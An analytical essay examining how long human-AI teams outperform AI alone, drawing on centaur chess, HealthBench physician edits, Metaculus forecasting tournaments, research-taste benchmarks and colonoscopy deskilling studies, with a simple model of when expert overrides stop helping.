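Edwards argues that until recently humans could see plans too far ahead for an engine to find. In one earlier game, engines preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, and he found a different move that led to a winning endgame. In the world final, he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to make his opponent, Sergey Osipov, advance a pawn. He believed he could force the pawn to advance further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

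Edwards says that winning became much harder once engines began to use neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples. He thinks long manoeuvres in blocked positions may be the main hope left for humans. But his best example of such a manoeuvre did not win the game, so it shows a plan that might have been useful but did not change the result.

A more basic problem with Edwards's account is that it lacks a comparison. Every serious player in an ICCF final uses engines, and nobody has entered a current engine with a novice copying its moves. Edwards's victory therefore can't show whether his ideas did better than the same engine would have done with more computing time. A plan the engine ignored may also have been a bad one. But an engine can be much stronger than any human overall and still misjudge certain positions, as Stockfish did in Naroditsky's drawn game.

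### Whether humans add nothing or draws hide what they add

The draws have two possible explanations. Humans may no longer find anything that engines miss. Alternatively, they may still improve some moves, but rarely by enough to win a game. Many strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, and engines now almost always avoid such mistakes.

A human contribution would be difficult to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine makes a losing mistake in one game out of 100, and a human partner prevents half of these mistakes without adding any. In games against the engine alone, the centaur would win 1% of the time, lose 0.5% and draw the rest. It would take about 2,400 games for this lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, while the comparison in the 2014 tournament had only 96 games.

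Frequent draws can make it hard to tell whether a human helps or harms the engine. The article that quotes Kasparov's rule says that by the mid-2010s humans were "just adding noise", but a human who made the engine's moves slightly worse might still draw nearly every game. Many players may accept the engine's first choice on most moves, which would neither help nor harm it.

The two explanations predict different results in a tournament that started from difficult, unbalanced positions, with each side playing both colours. Zipproth proposed something similar in 2017, using fixed openings such as the King's Gambit to reduce draws. To measure the human contribution, the organisers would also have to enter the same engines without humans, on equal hardware. Regan's method of scoring moves also avoids the problem of draws, but it requires a way to detect the strongest engines' errors.

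Teams of humans and chess engines, known as centaurs, no longer have a visible advantage over engines alone in competition. The trend since 2007 suggests that any benefit from the human partner has become very small, but the evidence that humans now make engines play worse is much weaker than many accounts imply.

### How chess differs from medicine

Kasparov and Cowen used centaur chess, in which a human and an engine play as a team, as a model for human work with machines in general. In a discussion of avturchin's *gwern about centaurs*, a commenter objected to generalising from games with complete information and limited options to all human work. Gwern replied that, in that case, Kasparov and Cowen should not have generalised from chess when centaurs were winning. The objection applies equally to people who cite the decline of centaurs as proof that physicians will soon have nothing to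 add.

A chess engine has all the relevant information about the position, whereas a physician may know something about the patient that the AI does not have. The closest equivalent in chess is a player's knowledge of the opponent. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov partly because Osipov had handled it badly before, information that an engine analyzing only the board would not have.

The rules of chess are fixed and state exactly what each move does, so an engine can practise by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this way, and in 2017 it beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. A medical AI cannot generate real patients to learn from, and diseases, treatments and hospital equipment change over time.

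Chess has an exact score that both players accept. In medicine, the score depends on how people weigh missed disease against false alarms, and some outcomes never become known. Small improvements also count differently. A human-engine team gains nothing by finding a slightly better move in a game that is still drawn, but a physician who corrects a single serious error helps that patient.

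## How fast the human contribution shrinks

A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people working with engines still played better than engines alone ten years later. Here, the interval is the time from when AI alone matches experts on a task to when human-AI teams stop beating AI alone. Its length matters in every field where AI catches up with experts. In a hospital, for example, accuracy would remain a reason to keep physicians involved for years after AI matched them if the interval were long, but would stop being one almost immediately if it were close to zero.

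Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. How long people can still improve on AI's judgment after that is a separate question, and it depends on how the two are combined. A rule that divides cases between people and AI may beat AI alone for longer than an expert who sees the AI's advice and decides.

### What determines the length

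For yes-or-no judgments, a short calculation gives the point at which an advised expert stops helping. Suppose the expert is right in a share H of cases and the AI in a share A, their errors are independent, and the team keeps any answer they share. When only the expert is right, the expert rejects the AI's answer with probability c. When only the AI is right, the expert wrongly rejects its answer with probability b. Good overrides outnumber bad ones as long as

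A / (1 - A) < (c / b) × H / (1 - H)

The left side is the AI's odds of being right, which are 4 at 80% accuracy and 9 at 90%. The interval starts when the AI's odds equal the expert's and ends when the AI's odds have grown by a factor of c/b, which measures how selectively the expert overrides the AI.

The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions rejected wrong AI advice about 2.8 times as often as right advice. The ratio was about 1.9 for the clinicians who used GPT-5 on kidney cases and only 1.1 for the dermatologists Maron and colleagues tested. If experts with these ratios were right 80% of the time alone, they would stop improving on an AI once its accuracy reached about 92%, 88% and 82%, respectively.

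If the AI's error rate then halved every year, the interval would last about 15 months for the most selective of these groups and two months for the least. It would be shorter if the experts and the AI made some of the same mistakes, and longer if the experts learned to recognise the AI's mistakes.

### HealthBench and the lack of repeated tests

Researchers would have to test experts, AI alone and the team on the same task with several successive models to measure an interval directly. Few have done this. Each round takes more expert time, experts may remember the cases, and published cases can end up in the training data of later models. The trials of physicians using language models cover several generations of models, but they used different cases and scoring, so their results can't be compared as a series.

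OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) comes closest. It tests how well a model replies to health questions in a chat. A panel of 262 physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should contain and avoid, and a language model checked replies against it. OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies without AI, by editing answers from its September 2024 models, and by editing answers from its April 2025 models.

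| Models | Model answers alone | Physicians editing them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | about 0.28 | about 0.31 |
| April 2025 | about 0.49 | about 0.48 |

On HealthBench, physicians without AI scored about 0.13. Their edits slightly improved answers from the September 2024 models but did not improve answers from a newer generation seven months later. The full interval between models first matching physicians and physicians' edits no longer helping was longer than seven months, because the September 2024 models already scored far above unaided physicians. HealthBench does not show when models first matched physicians.

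The scores also reflect more than correct judgment. A rubric that gives points for each item covered rewards long replies, so a physician who cuts an overlong answer to what the patient needs may lose points. Physicians also don't usually write chat messages as part of their work, which probably lowered their unaided score. Physicians, rather than OpenAI, set the standard for a good answer, but OpenAI built both the test and the models.

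### Forecasting world events

Questions about future events, such as whether a government will fall by June, suit this comparison because nobody knows the answers when people and AI systems make their forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

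| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | -21.8 to -0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | -18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | -28.3 to -7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 | -28.6 to -11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | -4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | Difference not significant (p = 0.94) |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then nearly closed the gap within the following year. In the latest figures, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Such rankings involve a lot of luck, however.

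Results in other competitions are similar. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which has about 50 questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August, with the competition still under way. It also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans.

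ForecastBench compares humans and AI less directly than Metaculus does. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions. The two sets of scores are compared using a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound.

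Some researchers had announced parity much earlier, after testing models on questions that had already been resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, discounts those results because a model may have seen the outcome in its training data or in a search result. One system appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, but the result did not replicate on a different set. Dating the start of the interval from these tests would put it about two years too early.

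#### People and models forecasting together

*AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This figure measures how much the assistant helped people and doesn't compare them with the best AI working alone.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) organised 78 people into 26 teams, 14 of which could use one of four language models. It found that people's own abilities, rather than the model's test scores, predicted how well the teams with a model did. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with the model. Because these habits were not assigned and were correlated with ability, the experiment cannot show that teaching people a better habit would make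 them more accurate.

Metaculus has not scored a mixed team of Pros and bots, which would most directly test whether human forecasts still improve on the best AI. But the Pros' own forecasts may already partly combine human and AI judgment, because *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too. If they rely heavily on these models, the tie between Pros and bots suggests that people with AI no longer clearly beat AI alone.

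A formula that pooled the Pros' and bots' forecasts would probably still help. If two unbiased forecasts have errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.8, their average has a 10% lower mean squared error than either. The Pros and bots seem to be good at different questions. In the spring, the Pros won 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, although the samples were small.

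*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) measured the gain from pooling language models' forecasts with existing ones on 4,974 resolved questions. Most of the existing forecasts came from prediction markets or human crowds, and about a tenth came from statistical models. The paper measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The best of four language models had an error 25% higher than the existing forecasts, but adding the models' answers to those forecasts still reduced their error by 3.35%.

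In Tiwari and colleagues' analysis, combining a model with an existing forecast helps only if the model tends to be lower when the existing forecast is too high and higher when it is too low, however often the two disagree. Let d be the model's probability minus the existing forecast, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. Moving the existing forecast towards the model's by a fraction λ changes its error from e to e + λd. The best λ is minus the average of d × e divided by the average of d², which is positive only when the average of d × e is negative.

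The published figures also imply that the pooled forecasts had about 23% less error than the best language model alone. But the four models were small or old and, unlike the tournament bots, could not search the web. The models' corrections were smaller when more people had taken part in the market or crowd. When the model saw the existing forecast before answering, the possible gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half.

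### Judging research

The human contribution shrinks at different rates for different kinds of judgment. In tests of "research taste", the ability to tell which research is worth doing, better general models have not brought gains.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by a language model. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Models then had to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

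Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the scores can't be used to rank the models reliably.

This test scores models against the researchers' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering, which suggests that many of these choices have no clear answer. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

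*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human research communities went on to write, and also found that models lagged behind people. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The AI ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models had apparently not found good directions that people had missed.

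AI has already passed the experts on another part of research judgment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed problem in AI development and limited computing time. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

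The speed depends on the measure, even within this test. Judged on final results alone, ignoring computing time, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check.

The contrast between the two tests may mean that AI improves faster at judgments it can check against results. But it may come partly from the scoring, because a model can beat experts on experiments with measured outcomes but can hardly beat them at predicting their own preferences. Neither test included a human-AI team, so neither measures the interval itself.

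Change is also slower in ordinary professional work than on many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, including the two that lead its index of general ability. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Experts who lose or gain skill

The interval can also end because the experts get worse. In the calculation above, an expert whose unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 75% would have odds of 3 instead of 4. With the endoscopists' selectivity, the team would then stop beating the AI once the AI's accuracy reached about 89%, instead of 92%.

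The best-known evidence of such a loss, called deskilling, comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations performed without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this 6-point drop.

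The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes may explain the drop. Margondai and colleagues list several published objections: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The doctors may also have used AI for the patients they considered most likely to have growths, which would lower the rate among the rest.

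A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
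|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once they stopped, they performed no better or worse than before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. Two of the seven doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in this group.

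Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it could still persist in hospitals that use AI every day.

People may also pay less attention as AI improves, even if they keep their skills. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. They also note that automation left pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Experts need similar diagnostic and decision-making skills when they review an AI's answers.

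Training could work in the opposite direction by making experts more selective about which advice they reject, but there is little direct evidence for this. The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not separate the effect of its AI course from that of the language model, and radiologists in the prostate experiment did no better on the same scans after feedback on their accuracy. A clear test would give all experts the same AI and train a random half of them.

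Learning a skill with AI from the start may also have different effects from introducing AI later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work than those who learned without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

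Margondai and colleagues recommend showing experts the kinds of mistakes a system makes, and planting known errors in its output to measure how many the experts catch. A hospital that also recorded how often its experts rejected correct answers could estimate their selectivity, and repeat the test with each new model it installed.

### The interval by field

The table gives rough dates for the start and end of the interval in several fields. Most entries combine different studies, so they are much less certain than dates from a repeated experiment would be.

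| Field | When AI alone matched experts | Evidence on the team since then | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Ahead of engines in 2007–2008, no visible lead by 2017 | 10 to 20 years |
| Health questions in a chat | Before September 2024 | Slightly ahead with models of September 2024, not with those of April 2025 | Start unknown, over by April 2025 |
| Diagnosis from written cases | By 2024 | Usually level with AI alone or behind it | Short or zero |
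| Prostate MRI | By 2025 | Behind AI alone in reader studies | Short or zero |
| Hurricane tracks | Unknown, since forecasters always use models | Behind the best AI model in 2025, its first season in use | No sign of one |
| Breast screening | About level with one human reader | A routing rule beat AI alone in simulations | Possibly still running |
| World events | About level in 2026 | No test of Pros combined with the best bots | Just beginning, if parity holds |
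| Choosing research proposals | Not yet | No test | Not started |

The nature of the tasks may explain these differences. AI can learn quickly where feedback is easy to get, it has all the relevant information, and an exact score shows whether an answer was right. Hurricane track forecasts can be scored exactly, with decades of recorded outcomes to learn from, and the experiments in TasteVal give results within hours. Choosing between research proposals has none of these advantages.

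However, chess has all three advantages to the highest degree and also the longest interval in the table. One explanation is that these advantages mainly determine how soon AI reaches expert level, rather than how long people can still contribute afterwards. Another is that AI progressed more slowly in the years after 1997 than it has since 2024, so the same improvement took longer. One old case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

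The inference is also weak for other reasons. It rests on only eight fields, and the three features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell which one matters. The fields also differ in how people work with AI. Centaurs could spend hours testing an engine's ideas, while a radiologist often has minutes. Exact scoring may speed up the loss of the human contribution, but it also makes that loss easier to detect. Where experts' opinions are the only standard, as in choosing research proposals, AI could overtake the experts without the scores showing it.
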